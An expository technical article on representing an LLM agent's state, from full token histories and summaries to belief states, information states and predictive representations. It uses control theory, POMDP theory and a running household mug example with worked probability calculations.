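# Representing the internal state of an LLM agent: memory graphs, embedding spaces and hidden activations as state vectors

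## What an LLM agent carries from one step to the next

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model an observation, reads an action from its reply, carries out the action and returns the result. Agents repair software, fill in web forms and fetch objects around simulated houses. The model's weights normally stay fixed during a task, and in the simplest design the model retains nothing between calls. A result from three steps ago can therefore affect the next action only if some part of the system carries it forward. The agent's state is whatever passes from one step to the next to represent everything that happened before.

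Some LLM agents carry the whole transcript from one step to the next. Others carry a written summary, a graph of objects and events, a single vector, or the model's hidden activations. These choices differ in how much of the past they preserve, how well they support prediction and feedback control, and the resources they require.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the simple loop behind Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a programmer's own machine. The program first assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. Software converts this text into tokens, whole numbers that each identify an entry in the model's vocabulary, typically a word or part of one. The model produces output tokens one at a time, and software converts them back into text. That text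 is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists files. If it is a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message.

Codex sends the whole conversation with every call, so the server does not need to keep anything from the previous call. The interaction history (all instructions, observations and actions up to the current step) is therefore the state. It must fit in the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call, including both input and output. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, which can be enough to fill the window.

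A household task is an easier example to follow than a code base. *EnvRL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents, describes the usual setting, in which observations are short texts about the scene and its objects, and actions are text commands, typically from a list the environment allows. Suppose the user tells a household agent, "Put a clean mug on the desk; use the blue one only if there is no other."

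| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open cabinet 1 | Cabinet 1 is empty |
| 2 | Go to the sink | There is a blue mug in the sink |
| 3 | Go to the shelf | There is a dirty white mug on the shelf |
| 4 | Take the white mug | The white mug is in hand |
| 5 | Wash the white mug | The white mug is clean |

The agent should now take the white mug to the desk. But the newest observation doesn't mention a desk, so an agent that saw only that line would have no reason to go there. The next action depends on which mug the agent holds, whether that mug is clean, where the agent has looked, and what the user asked for, including the condition.

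These facts behave differently over time. The mug's cleanliness changed during the task, so the line from step 5 must override the one from step 3. The list of searched places only grows, and it matters because of the words "only if there is no other". No single observation can establish that a house contains no other mug, but a record of the places searched might. The user's condition arrived before step 1 and no later observation repeats it, so if it drops out of the state after step 2, the agent has no apparent reason to reject the blue mug in the sink.

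### Inside one model call

Most current LLMs are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. Each layer then revises the vector at every token position. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) explains that positions exchange information in the part of the layer called self-attention. Because of self-attention, the vector at the word "clean" in step 5 can reflect that the thing in question is a white mug. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the vector at the last position. All the numbers that the layers compute along the way are hidden activations.

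Researchers call a token's initial vector its embedding. They also use the word for a fixed-length vector that an encoder, often a separate model, computes from a whole text, so that similar texts get nearby vectors. This second kind of embedding can serve as an agent's state because one vector can represent a full page of history.

### State, input, disturbance and output

Control theory had a precise notion of state long before there were language models. Its basic description of a system takes two equations:

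x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = h(x(t))

Here x is the state, u is the input a controller chooses, w is a disturbance it does not control, and y is the measured output. The function f turns the present state into the next one, and h determines how much of the state appears in the output.

The state of a car on a long straight road is its position and speed. The pedals and gears are the input, gusts of wind are a disturbance, and a display that shows only position is the output. In the textbook definition given by Bhargava and colleagues, the reachable set of a starting state contains every state that some input can produce from there. The system is controllable if this set is the entire state space for every starting state. With an accelerator, a brake and a reverse gear, the driver can in principle bring the car to any position and any speed within its range. With only a brake, the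 driver can slow down and stop but can't speed up or go back, so most states are unreachable.

A system is observable if its outputs over some stretch of time are enough to work out its state. One reading of a car's position display doesn't give its speed, but two readings a second apart do, so the car is observable. If the car had only a speedometer, it would not be observable, because someone who didn't know where it started could not work out its position from the speed readings.

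Frazzoli (2011), in *State-space Models*, a lecture at MIT, defines the state at a given time as the information that, together with the inputs from then on, determines the future outputs. A car's position and speed are a state in this sense. The choice of state is never unique. Given a record of the pedals, the car's position now and its position a second ago would work as well as position and speed. Frazzoli adds that some choices are better than others, in particular those that use the fewest variables. A good state summarises the past for prediction, but it need not resemble the past or allow anyone to reconstruct it. There are formal tests for whether a state predicts the future outputs.

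These symbols can describe an agent in two ways. In the first, the agent is the controller and the house is the system, so u is a command such as "wash the white mug", y is the observation that comes back, and w might be a housemate taking the blue mug. In the second, the agent or its model is the system and a developer is the controller. Bhargava and colleagues take this second view of the model alone, with the sequence of tokens so far as the state, prompt tokens as the input, and the latest stretch of text as the output. The claim that "the agent is controllable" is ambiguous unless it specifies which arrangement it refers to. A developer might be able to make the model write any command on the list, but if the house contains no mug, the developer still can't get one onto the desk.

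### Partial observation and the three things called "state"

The agent in the house sees only one shelf or cabinet at a time and never sees x. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes the cycle for LLM agents. The world is in some hidden state, and the agent chooses an action based on its history of observations and actions. The world then moves to a new hidden state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. The new state produces the next observation, also probabilistically. A reward, if there is one, measures success.

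In that paper's example, an office agent changes a customer record or a configuration file and gets back the updated record, a success message or an error, but it doesn't see the rest of the company's digital workspace. Writing the full state of such an environment into the context window is generally infeasible, partly because the state is too large and partly because the agent can't access much of it.

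So the agent has to act on its history instead. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) spells out what that involves for a language model. One function, φ, writes the history h out as a string of tokens, the model samples a continuation y, and a second function, ψ, parses an action from y. The probability that the agent takes action a is then

π(a | h) = P[ψ(y) = a], where the model draws y given φ(h).

If the text contains no valid action, the parser returns an "abstain" value, and the surrounding program typically retries or falls back on a default. In the mug task, the parser would accept "take the white mug" but would probably abstain on "grab the nicer one". The parser and φ are as much a part of the agent as the model is. If φ leaves out step 1, even the best model gets no information about the empty cabinet.

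*Represented but Not Used* (2026) uses separate notation for three things that "state" could mean here. The first is the underlying state of the environment. The second is the "decision state", which consists of the current observation and the interaction history. The third is the model's hidden representation of that decision state at a given layer.

Other papers are less helpful to someone who reads several in a row. The symbol s_t stands for the condition of the world in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, for the observation in *EnvRL*, and for the agent's record in *Represented but Not Used*. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, a survey, even use two meanings in one article: the state is the growing token sequence where they discuss prompting, and the hidden activations across layers where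 they treat the model as a dynamical system. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, avoid the clash by giving the record a letter of its own, M, and a state-update function μ:

M(t) = μ(M(t−1), O(t), Z(t−1), E(t−1))

The new record depends on the old record, the new observation O, the previous reasoning Z and the feedback E from the last action. Most candidate designs for an agent's state are different choices of M and μ.

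The world, the agent's record and the model's activations can disagree, and each kind of mismatch needs a different fix. If a housemate has taken the blue mug since step 2, the record is out of date, and only looking at the sink again will help. If the record lists the white mug as both "dirty" and "clean" and the activations reflect the older line, the model has the information but has processed it badly, so more observation would not fix the problem.

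In an ordinary transformer that reads only text, the weights and the tokens in the context window determine the activations, apart from small numerical differences. The activations therefore cannot contain anything about this particular house that is missing from the tokens. They can, however, hold the information in a more usable form, for example after the model has worked out that the white mug satisfies the user's condition. If a designer carries activations forward but discards the tokens that produced them, the remaining text is no longer guaranteed to contain all the information in the activations.

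### Three clocks

In the equations above, t has counted steps so far, but it doesn't have to. The first component of a system in Bhargava and colleagues' general definition is its time set, the series of moments at which the state changes. An LLM agent has three candidate time sets.

An LLM agent's computation has three nested timescales. The slowest is the task step, which consists of an action and an observation. Within a step, the model generates the action token by token. *AgentOCR* (2026) defines an action as a sequence of tokens that can include intermediate reasoning as well as the command. For each token, the model passes its vectors through one layer after another. If we assume 32 layers, 40 tokens per reply and 6 steps, which are invented but ordinary numbers, the mug task takes 240 output tokens and 7,680 layer updates, not counting the work of reading the prompt.

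The choice of representation determines whether the state changes by agent step, token or layer. A written summary or a memory graph normally changes once per step, or less often. The token history grows with every token, as does the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for past tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Methods that alter hidden activations work between layers. The notation can also be confusing, because Nosrati and colleagues' survey uses t to count tokens in its equations for prompting and layers in those for one method of activation control.

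The clocks also differ in what information becomes available during a tick. New information about the house arrives only with an observation, at the end of a step. A controller that adjusts activations at layer 20 can react to what the model has computed by layer 19, but it learns nothing new about the mug until the action is over. Success on a fast clock is therefore rather weak evidence of success on a slow one. Bhargava and colleagues' experiments, for instance, tested whether a prompt could make the model produce one chosen next token, and they left chatbots and tool-using models to future work.

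### How much of the past to keep

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) builds two versions of an agent, one with a long memory and one with a short memory. The agent uses tools to gather evidence and estimate a probability for a yes-or-no question. At each step it writes down a belief, which consists of its current estimate and a summary of the evidence in words. In the long-memory version, the prompt contains the fixed instructions and every past action, observation and belief. In the short-memory version, it contains only the instructions, the latest belief, and the latest action and its result.

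In the mug task, both versions keep the user's condition because it is part of the instructions. The short version includes the empty cabinet only if the agent noted it when it had no obvious use. Many agents use a cruder method than either. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) follows earlier work in using the task description plus as much recent history as fits in the context window. It treats this text as an approximation of the belief state, the probability distribution over the hidden conditions of the world given the history. This method drops the oldest observations first, whether or not they still matter.

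Keeping the full history also uses many tokens. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens and the task runs for 100 steps. The history grows to 50,000 tokens, but because every call sends all of it again, the calls together contain about 2.5 million. Sending a 1,000-token summary plus the latest 500 tokens would reduce the total to 150,000, not counting the tokens used to write the summaries. Bolin confirms the quadratic growth for Codex, but explains that the server can reuse its earlier computation as long as each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. The computation needed to run the model then grows only linearly. The history still takes up space in the context window, so once the conversation passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute.

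Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1996) showed in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that the solution of a POMDP can sometimes be turned into a controller that needs only a finite memory. Their method starts from a complete mathematical model of the problem, which the designer of an LLM agent hardly ever has. The designer must still choose a state, and judge how much of the past it needs to keep and what resources that will take.

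## When a summary of the past is a sufficient state

A summary can replace the interaction history for one purpose and fail for another. In the mug task, the note "holding the white mug, which is clean" is enough to choose the next action, provided the user's instruction stays in the prompt, but not to answer "What was in cabinet 1?" A state is sufficient for a purpose if an agent that has it would do no better with the history as well. The full history is always sufficient. In control theory, the purpose is usually to predict future outputs, but an agent's designer may care only about rewards, the next action, or whether the task succeeds. A state can generally be smaller when it has less to preserve.

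### A mug and an unreliable sensor

Suppose the agent is holding a mug that is clean with probability 0.5, and it can't tell by looking. It has a dirt sensor that is right 80% of the time, with errors that are independent across readings. After two readings, the agent must either place the mug on the desk or wash it first. The reward for placing the mug without washing it is 1 if it is clean and −5 if it is dirty. Washing first takes time, so the reward is 0.5 in either case.

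Bayes' rule gives the probability that the mug is clean after two "clean" readings:

(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.34 ≈ 0.94

If p is the probability that the mug is clean, placing it gives an average reward of p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5. This is more than 0.5 only if p is above about 0.92.

| Readings | How often they occur | Probability that the mug is clean | Average payment for placing | Better choice |
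|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean, clean | 34% | 0.94 | 0.65 | Place |
| dirty, clean | 16% | 0.50 | −2.00 | Wash |
| clean, dirty | 16% | 0.50 | −2.00 | Wash |
| dirty, dirty | 34% | 0.06 | −4.65 | Wash |

If the state keeps only the last reading, "clean, clean" and "dirty, clean" produce the same state, in which the probability that the mug is clean is 0.8. Placing the mug then has an expected reward of 6 × 0.8 − 5 = −0.2, so the agent washes it. Washing is the better choice after "dirty, clean", but after "clean, clean" its expected reward is about 0.15 lower than that of placing the mug. Averaged over all four cases, the agent's reward is 0.50, compared with 0.55 if it used the full history. An agent with no sensor would also average 0.50 by always washing.

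A single bit that records whether both readings were "clean" takes up no more room than the last reading, yet it leads to the better choice in all four cases, so the coarse state's small size is not why it fails. The number of "clean" readings minus the number of "dirty" ones is also a sufficient state, for a run of any length, because each "clean" reading multiplies the odds by four and each "dirty" one divides them by four.

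### Preserving predictions and beliefs

Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, build a state entirely out of predictions. They begin with tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "use the sensor, read 'clean', use it again, read 'clean'". Its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. For a test t after a history h,

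P(t | h) = P(ht) / P(h)

where ht is the history followed by the test. Take a list of q tests and their predictions, p(h) = [P(t₁ | h), …, P(t_q | h)]. This list is a predictive state representation, or PSR, if it determines the prediction for every other test, so that P(t | h) = f_t(p(h)) for every history h.

One test is enough for the mug. The probability that the next reading is "clean" equals 0.2 + 0.6p, which is 0.76 after "clean, clean" and 0.5 after "dirty, clean". This number determines p, and p determines the probability of any later series of readings. The agent can also update a PSR without rereading the history. After action a and observation o, the new prediction for test tᵢ is P(a o tᵢ | h) / P(a o | h), where the numerator and denominator are both predictions for tests.

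A window of recent steps is not always a sufficient state, as Littman and colleagues show with a row of five positions. The action "float" moves the system one position left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the far right. The observation is 1 if the system was already at the far right when it reset, and 0 otherwise. Starting from the far right, the chance that a reset gives 1 is 1 after no floats, 0.5 after one or two, and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. No window of the last k steps can reproduce these numbers, because after k floats in a row the window looks the same no matter how many floats came before it. Two predictions are enough to serve as the state: the chance of a 1 if the agent resets now, and the chance if it floats once and then resets.

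They prove that any environment with a finite POMDP model has a linear PSR, in which every f_t is a weighted sum, with no more tests than the smallest such model has hidden states. The two-test solution above is smaller than the five-test one their construction finds, but its update rule is nonlinear. They leave open how to learn the tests from data, and they consider only prediction, without reward.

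Causal states, from computational mechanics, rest on the same idea. Two histories belong to the same causal state exactly when they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original definitions cover systems without a controller and emphasise the smallest possible state.

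A belief state stores the probability b(x) = P(x | h) of each hidden condition x given the history h. To update it, the agent adjusts the probabilities for how its action may have changed the world, multiplies each one by the chance of the new observation under that condition, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) describe the belief state as a sufficient statistic of the past for future events, and report that researchers have found such states inside transformers trained to predict a process.

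In the sensor example the belief state is the single number p, but in a house it can be far larger than the transcript. Ten objects that could each be in any of twenty places have about ten trillion possible arrangements, and an exact belief state needs a probability for each unless the problem's structure allows a shorter form. Updating the belief state also requires a model of the environment. Subramanian and colleagues stress this second difficulty, because an agent in an unknown environment can't construct a belief state from its observations alone.

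### Preserving rewards, action values or actions

An agent that wants to earn rewards doesn't have to predict everything it will see. Subramanian and colleagues define an information state with this in mind. Let σ be the function that turns a history h into a state z = σ(h). For every history and every action a, two conditions must hold:

(P1) E[reward | h, a] = E[reward | σ(h), a]

(P2) P(next state | h, a) = P(next state | σ(h), a)

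A sufficient state must give the right expected reward for each action and predict the next state as well as the history would. An agent can then provably plan using the state alone. It can compute the value of each action in each state by working backwards from the last step, and the action with the highest value is also the best one given the full history.

P2 is abstract, so they offer two conditions that are easier to check in its place. The agent must be able to compute the new state from the old state, the action and the observation, and the state must predict the next observation as well as the history does. Together, these conditions are stronger than P2. Suppose the house has a television, and the agent's observations include whatever is on the screen. If the programmes affect neither the mugs nor the payment, a state that leaves them out can satisfy P1 and P2, even though it predicts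 the next observation badly. An LLM agent's observations often contain pages of irrelevant text, so a state that only has to satisfy P1 and P2 can be considerably smaller.

Some information states are simple enough for a designer to write down. In a machine-maintenance example, an operator either runs a machine or stops to inspect it, after which it may be repaired or replaced. The operator needs only the machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then, and this pair remains an information state even if the operator doesn't know how quickly the machine wears out. A note such as "blue mug in the sink, seen four steps ago" has the same form.

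The bit that recorded whether both readings were "clean" fails P2, although it gives the right action after two readings. Suppose two more "clean" readings arrive. An agent that began with "clean, dirty" should now place the mug, since the "clean" readings lead by two. An agent that began with "dirty, dirty" is back at a probability of 0.5 and should wash. Both agents had the same bit after two readings, so no rule for updating the bit can be right for both.

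In environments that the agent observes fully, the corresponding idea is bisimulation, which, according to the 2022 survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, groups situations only if they have the same rewards and the same transitions over the groups. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares this scheme, under the name model-irrelevance, with weaker ones. Some of these depend on the value of an action, Q(h, a), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows a given policy afterwards. According to *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026), a Q-irrelevance abstraction preserves only action values, and a π-irrelevance abstraction preserves only the action that a policy selects.

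Jong and Stone, who proposed policy irrelevance as a basis for abstraction, observed that testing whether situations share a one-step model requires the true model of the environment. Comparing the best actions avoids that requirement, but those actions have to be known first. The criterion is therefore awkward for an agent that is still learning, and also because it can group situations in which the same action is best but has very different values.

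The table gives the condition under which two histories, h and h′, may share a state.

| What the state preserves | Condition |
|---|---|
| Future observations | P(t \| h) = P(t \| h′) for every test t |
| Belief over hidden conditions | P(x \| h) = P(x \| h′) for every hidden condition x |
| Rewards and transitions | For every action, the same expected reward and the same probability of each next state |
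| Action values | Q(h, a) = Q(h′, a) for every action a |
| Chosen action | π(h) = π(h′) |
| Task success | No condition on pairs; the agent's overall success rate must stay high enough |

After two sensor readings, there are four possible histories. Grouping them by belief gives three groups. Grouping them by action values gives the same three, because placing the mug has a different value at each of the three probabilities. Only two groups are needed to determine which action is chosen.

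### How much value an approximate state can lose

A useful state for an LLM agent will usually satisfy these conditions only approximately. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) note in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that exact abstractions do not reduce the number of states in environments where no two situations are exactly alike, and transcripts of LLM agents are practically never identical.

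Subramanian and colleagues allow two kinds of error. The reward error ε_t is the largest difference, over all histories and actions at step t, between the true expected reward and the one estimated from the state. The prediction error δ_t is the largest distance between the true distribution of the next state and the predicted one. If the agent plans with these estimates, its loss compared with the best possible use of the full history is at most 2α_t:

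V_t(h) − V_t^π(h) ≤ 2α_t

α_t = ε_t + Σ [ρ(V̂_τ) δ_{τ−1} + ε_τ], summing over τ = t+1, …, T

V_t(h) is the most reward an agent can expect from history h until the final step T. V_t^π(h) is the reward it can expect if it follows the plan based on the state. V̂_τ is the estimated value of each state at step τ, and ρ(V̂_τ) measures how much a wrong prediction of the next state can matter. If every possible next state has the same estimated value, ρ is zero and the prediction error has no effect. The factor of 2 appears because the estimates can be too low for the best plan and too high for the chosen one.

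The size of ρ depends on how the distance between distributions is measured. Subramanian and his co-authors define total variation distance as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the usual figure, and ρ is then half the range of V̂. If a task pays 1 for success and 0 for failure at the end, values lie between 0 and 1, so ρ is at most 0.5. Suppose there is no reward error and δ is 0.02 at every step, which means the prediction puts one percentage point of probability on the wrong outcomes. Over 6 steps the bound is 2 × 5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.1, so the success rate falls by at most 10 percentage points. Over 51 steps the bound reaches 1, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 1.

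For tasks without a fixed end, researchers usually discount rewards, so that a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its value, with γ below 1. For state abstraction in a fully observed environment, the bound becomes

2ε / (1 − γ) + γ δ span(r) / (1 − γ)²

where span(r) is the difference between the largest and smallest rewards. At γ = 0.99 the second term multiplies δ by 9,900 times that span. The comparable bound by Abel and colleagues grew with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), so the newer result is tighter by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 in this case.

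The bound can still be very loose. In the sensor example, only one decision remains after the second reading, so α is the reward error. With the state that keeps the last reading, the estimated reward for placing the mug after "dirty, clean" is −0.2, but the true value is −2. This error of 1.8 is the largest, and it gives a bound of 3.6 on a loss that is at most 0.15. Most of the error makes no difference because the agent would wash the mug at either value.

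*Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) bounds the loss in a setting without probabilities, where the controller guards against the worst case. The paper describes its learning example as a toy problem and leaves realistic problems with large spaces to future work. Large spaces are a severe difficulty for LLM agents, because the errors in Subramanian's bound are maxima over all possible histories and nobody can check every text an agent might read. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying which errors matter than for certifying a particular summary.

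### Preserving only task success

Chittepu and colleagues avoid models and action values altogether. They fix an agent π, which stays the same throughout, and look for a state that lets this agent keep succeeding. The state-update function φ computes

s_t = φ(s_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1})

from the old state, the new observation and the last action. The user's instruction stays in the prompt and is not part of s_t. They write J(π∘φ) for the success rate of the agent when it sees only this state, J(π_full) for its success rate with the full history, and T(φ) for the average number of input tokens per step. The aim is to

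maximise J(π∘φ) − λT(φ), subject to J(π∘φ) ≥ 0.9 × J(π_full)

where λ sets the price of a token. The state must also use fewer tokens than the simple program from which their search begins. If the agent succeeds in 80% of tasks with the full history, it must succeed in at least 72% with the state.

They compare this criterion with two stricter ones. Behaviour matching requires the agent to choose its actions with nearly the same probabilities as it would with the full history. It adds up the mismatch over the H steps of a task:

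B(φ) = Σ E[TV(π_full(· | h_t), π(· | s_t))], summing over t = 1, …, H

TV is the usual total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common. The average E covers the histories that arise when the agent acts on the state. This detail matters because one odd action can take the agent somewhere that the full-history agent never goes, so a comparison on old transcripts alone would miss part of the mismatch. Performance matching drops the comparison of actions and requires only that the two success rates be close. For tasks that end in either success or failure, the paper proves that

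J(π_full) − J(π∘φ) ≤ |J(π_full) − J(π∘φ)| ≤ B(φ)

The left-hand inequality holds because no number exceeds its absolute value. The right-hand inequality holds because the full-history agent's chance of success after any action lies between 0 and 1, so drawing a single action from the other agent's distribution changes the chance of success by at most the TV between the two distributions. Adding up these bounds over the run gives B(φ). If the TV averages 0.01 over 20 steps, the success rates differ by at most 20 percentage points.

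Behaviour matching within some tolerance therefore implies performance matching within the same tolerance, which in turn implies a bounded loss of success. Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose an agent takes the left of two identical clean mugs when it has the full history and the right one when it has only the state. The TV at that step is 1, though both runs succeed. Or suppose a shorter state raises the success rate from 60% to 85%. This state meets a limit on losses but fails performance matching with a tolerance of 10 points, because the success rates differ by 25 points.

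Every state that meets a stricter criterion also meets the looser ones, so the smallest state under a looser criterion can't be larger than the smallest under a stricter one, though they may be the same size. The looser criterion allows a smaller state when the agent reacts to details that don't affect success. For example, if the order in which the agent opened the cabinets influences which mug it picks up, the state may have to include that order to match the agent's behaviour, but not to limit lost success.

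But the looser criterion can accept states with serious faults. A success rate is an average, so it can conceal a complete failure in a rare kind of case. Suppose the agent always succeeds with the full history, 8% of the mugs in the test set are dirty, and a proposed state omits cleanliness. The agent might fail on every dirty mug and still succeed 92% of the time, which is within the tolerance. The criterion can also miss faults that the scoring program doesn't check for. If the program checks only for a clean mug on the desk, a state that omits the white mug on the shelf could pass even though the agent then uses the blue one against the user's wishes.

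A state that is sufficient for one model may not be sufficient for another. Chittepu and colleagues warn that a weaker model may need to be told things that a stronger one can infer, and they recommend searching for a new state whenever the agent changes. Designers would therefore have to repeat the search each time they replace the underlying model.

### Why later steps can't recover discarded information

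Information theory sets a limit that applies to every kind of state. The mutual information I(F; H) measures how much, on average, knowing H reduces uncertainty about F. Let F be some fact the agent needs, H the history, S a state that the agent computes from H, and g any later processing of S that receives no other information about this particular house. The data-processing inequality states that

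I(F; g(S)) ≤ I(F; S) ≤ I(F; H)

In the sensor example, both readings together carry about 0.46 bits of information about whether the mug is clean, and the last reading alone carries about 0.28. Once the update has discarded the earlier reading, no reasoning about what remains can recover the other 0.18 bits, even with a larger model or a better prompt at the next step. A third reading would provide new information, but the agent has to take another action to get it.

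Keeping the transcript in a file lets the agent look up whatever the update left out, but the file is then part of the state, and storing it and retrieving from it take resources.

The inequality does not measure how easily a model can use the information. A model may miss an answer that is in a 50,000-token transcript, and it may act better on a short state that contains less information. An ideal decision-maker could never do worse with the full history than with a state computed from it, because it could compute the state itself, but an LLM is not an ideal decision-maker.

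### Three ways to test a state

The most direct test of sufficiency is to replace the history with the state and rerun the agent on the same tasks. The agent should use the state from the first step onward, so that mistakes have time to build up. One run is seldom enough, because with 100 tasks and a true success rate of 80%, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 4 points. Chittepu and colleagues repeated the comparison three times on 254 tasks that their search had not used, and found no systematic difference between state and history. This test measures what most designers care about, but only for one model, one set of tasks and one definition of success. It also gives little indication of which missing fact caused a failure. To find out, a designer can hide parts of the state one at a time and see which omissions reduce success.

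A second test checks whether the history still improves prediction once the state is known. One trains a predictor on the state and the next action, trains another that also receives the history, and compares them on new data. For a quantity Y, such as the next reward or observation, a sufficient state satisfies

I(Y; H | S, A) = 0

where A is the next action. In the sensor example, the state that keeps the last reading gives a probability of 0.68 that another "clean" will follow a "clean". With both readings, the figure is 0.76 after "clean, clean" and 0.5 after "dirty, clean", so the history clearly helps. It adds nothing to the running count of "clean" minus "dirty" readings. Subramanian and colleagues use a related idea to learn a state in the first place, by training it to reduce a weighted sum of the squared reward error and the squared prediction error.

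This test can mislead in both directions. If Y includes the television programme, the history may improve prediction in ways that no decision depends on, so rewards and later states are better targets than raw observations. If the history does not improve prediction, the predictor may be too weak to use it, which is hard to rule out when transcripts are long.

A designer can also search for two histories that lead to the same state but have no best action in common. "Clean, clean" and "dirty, clean" are such a pair for the state that keeps only the last reading. One pair proves that the state is insufficient for choosing the best action, because no single choice is best for both histories, and it points to the missing fact. In a simulator, the search can group recorded histories by state and try the available actions after each history. Outside a simulator, someone has to judge which action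 was right, and a search that finds no pair may have covered too few histories.

Extending both histories with the same later events before comparing them can also reveal faults in a summary. "Clean, dirty" and "dirty, dirty" both call for washing, so the bit that records whether both readings were "clean" passes a check at that point. After two more "clean" readings, the right actions differ, which reveals the fault. For an LLM agent, the corresponding check gives two runs with the same summary the same next few observations. If one run should then put the blue mug on the desk and the other should open another cabinet, the summary is missing information about where the agent had already looked.

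## The full token history as the state

Codex includes its whole interaction history in every call until its context window is nearly full. An agent built this way needs no rule for deciding what to remember, because its state-update function only appends text. Researchers have studied the controllability and observability of this kind of state.

### From a function to a dynamical system

On its own, a language model gives the same next-token probabilities for the same text whenever it runs. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, call such a model a stateless map and show that it becomes a dynamical system when a program feeds its output back in. Picture a row of C slots with one token in each, where C is the length of the context window. At every tick each token moves one slot to the left, the token in the first slot drops out, and a new token enters the last slot:

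x₁(t+1) = x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₃(t)

…

x_C(t+1) = f(x₁(t), …, x_C(t)) + n(t)

Here f is the model together with its rule for picking a token, and n is the randomness of the sampling. Engineers call such a row a shift register. Every line except the last copies a token, so all the complicated behaviour comes from the last line, which fills one slot. In a conversation, the user and the model take turns filling that slot.

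Bhargava and colleagues use a sequence that grows instead:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) if the controller supplies a token

x(t+1) = x(t) + x′ otherwise, where the model draws x′ from P(x′ | x(t))

The plus sign means "append". Either the controller or the model writes the next token, never both, whereas in control theory the input and the system's own dynamics normally act on the state at the same time. In the mug task, the user's request and "Cabinet 1 is empty" are inputs, while the model generates "go to the sink".

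The two descriptions agree until the window is full, if blanks fill the unused slots. Until then, as *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) explains, a sequence can only turn into the same sequence with one more token, so the system never returns to an earlier state. Once the window is full, every state has the same length, and the system can return to earlier states of that length. The growing sequence has no maximum length, so it never repeats a state. But a real model can't read past its window, so once the sequence is longer than the window, it is a record of what happened and no longer the text from which the model computes its next token.

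Suppose the window holds 2,500 tokens, the user's request takes up 50, and each step adds 500. After step 5 the growing sequence has 2,550 tokens, and the shift register has dropped the first 50. The agent is now holding a clean white mug, but the instruction for where to put it is no longer in the window. The growing sequence still contains the request, but the model doesn't receive that part as input. Partly for this reason, few agents work as pure shift registers. Agents typically keep the instructions fixed at the front, and when the history outgrows the window they have a model summarise it, as Ruan, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *Folio*.

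### What the window determines, and what lies outside it

If the weights and sampling settings stay fixed, the tokens in the window determine the probability of every next token. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) treats a model with a window of K tokens as a K-order Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the previous K. Two agents with the same model and identical windows are equally likely to take any given action, even if one started a minute ago and the other has been running for a week.

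The context window is an exact state of the model, but not of the model and its environment together. If two runs of a coding agent have identical transcripts, but a colleague has just edited a file in one of them, both agents are equally likely to run the tests next, yet the results may differ. Files on a disk, records on a tool server and the actual position of a mug are all part of the environment's state.

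Text that the program has dropped from the context window is also outside the state, unless the agent can retrieve it. The system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and comes before the user's message, is part of the state because the model reads it at every step. Developers often don't show it to users, so a user's transcript can be missing part of the state even when the developer's is complete.

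### The objection that language models are stateless

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object to treating language-model agents as ordinary agents, partly because an LLM keeps no record of its prompts and outputs from one interaction to the next. They argue that an LLM in use therefore undergoes no state transition in the classical sense, as a conventional agent would, and just receives a new text.

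Soatto and colleagues accept the premise but reply that the loop supplies the state. Memory arises similarly in electronics. A NOR gate has no memory, since its output depends only on its present inputs, but two NOR gates can store a bit if each one's output is wired to the other's input. The bit is a property of the whole circuit, so inspecting either gate alone won't reveal it.

Perrier and Bennett anticipate this reply. They grant that adding the history to the prompt makes an agent's answers more consistent, but say that the underlying model is still stateless, so any persistence depends on how someone selects, summarises or appends the earlier text. They also note that small changes in this text can produce large changes in output.

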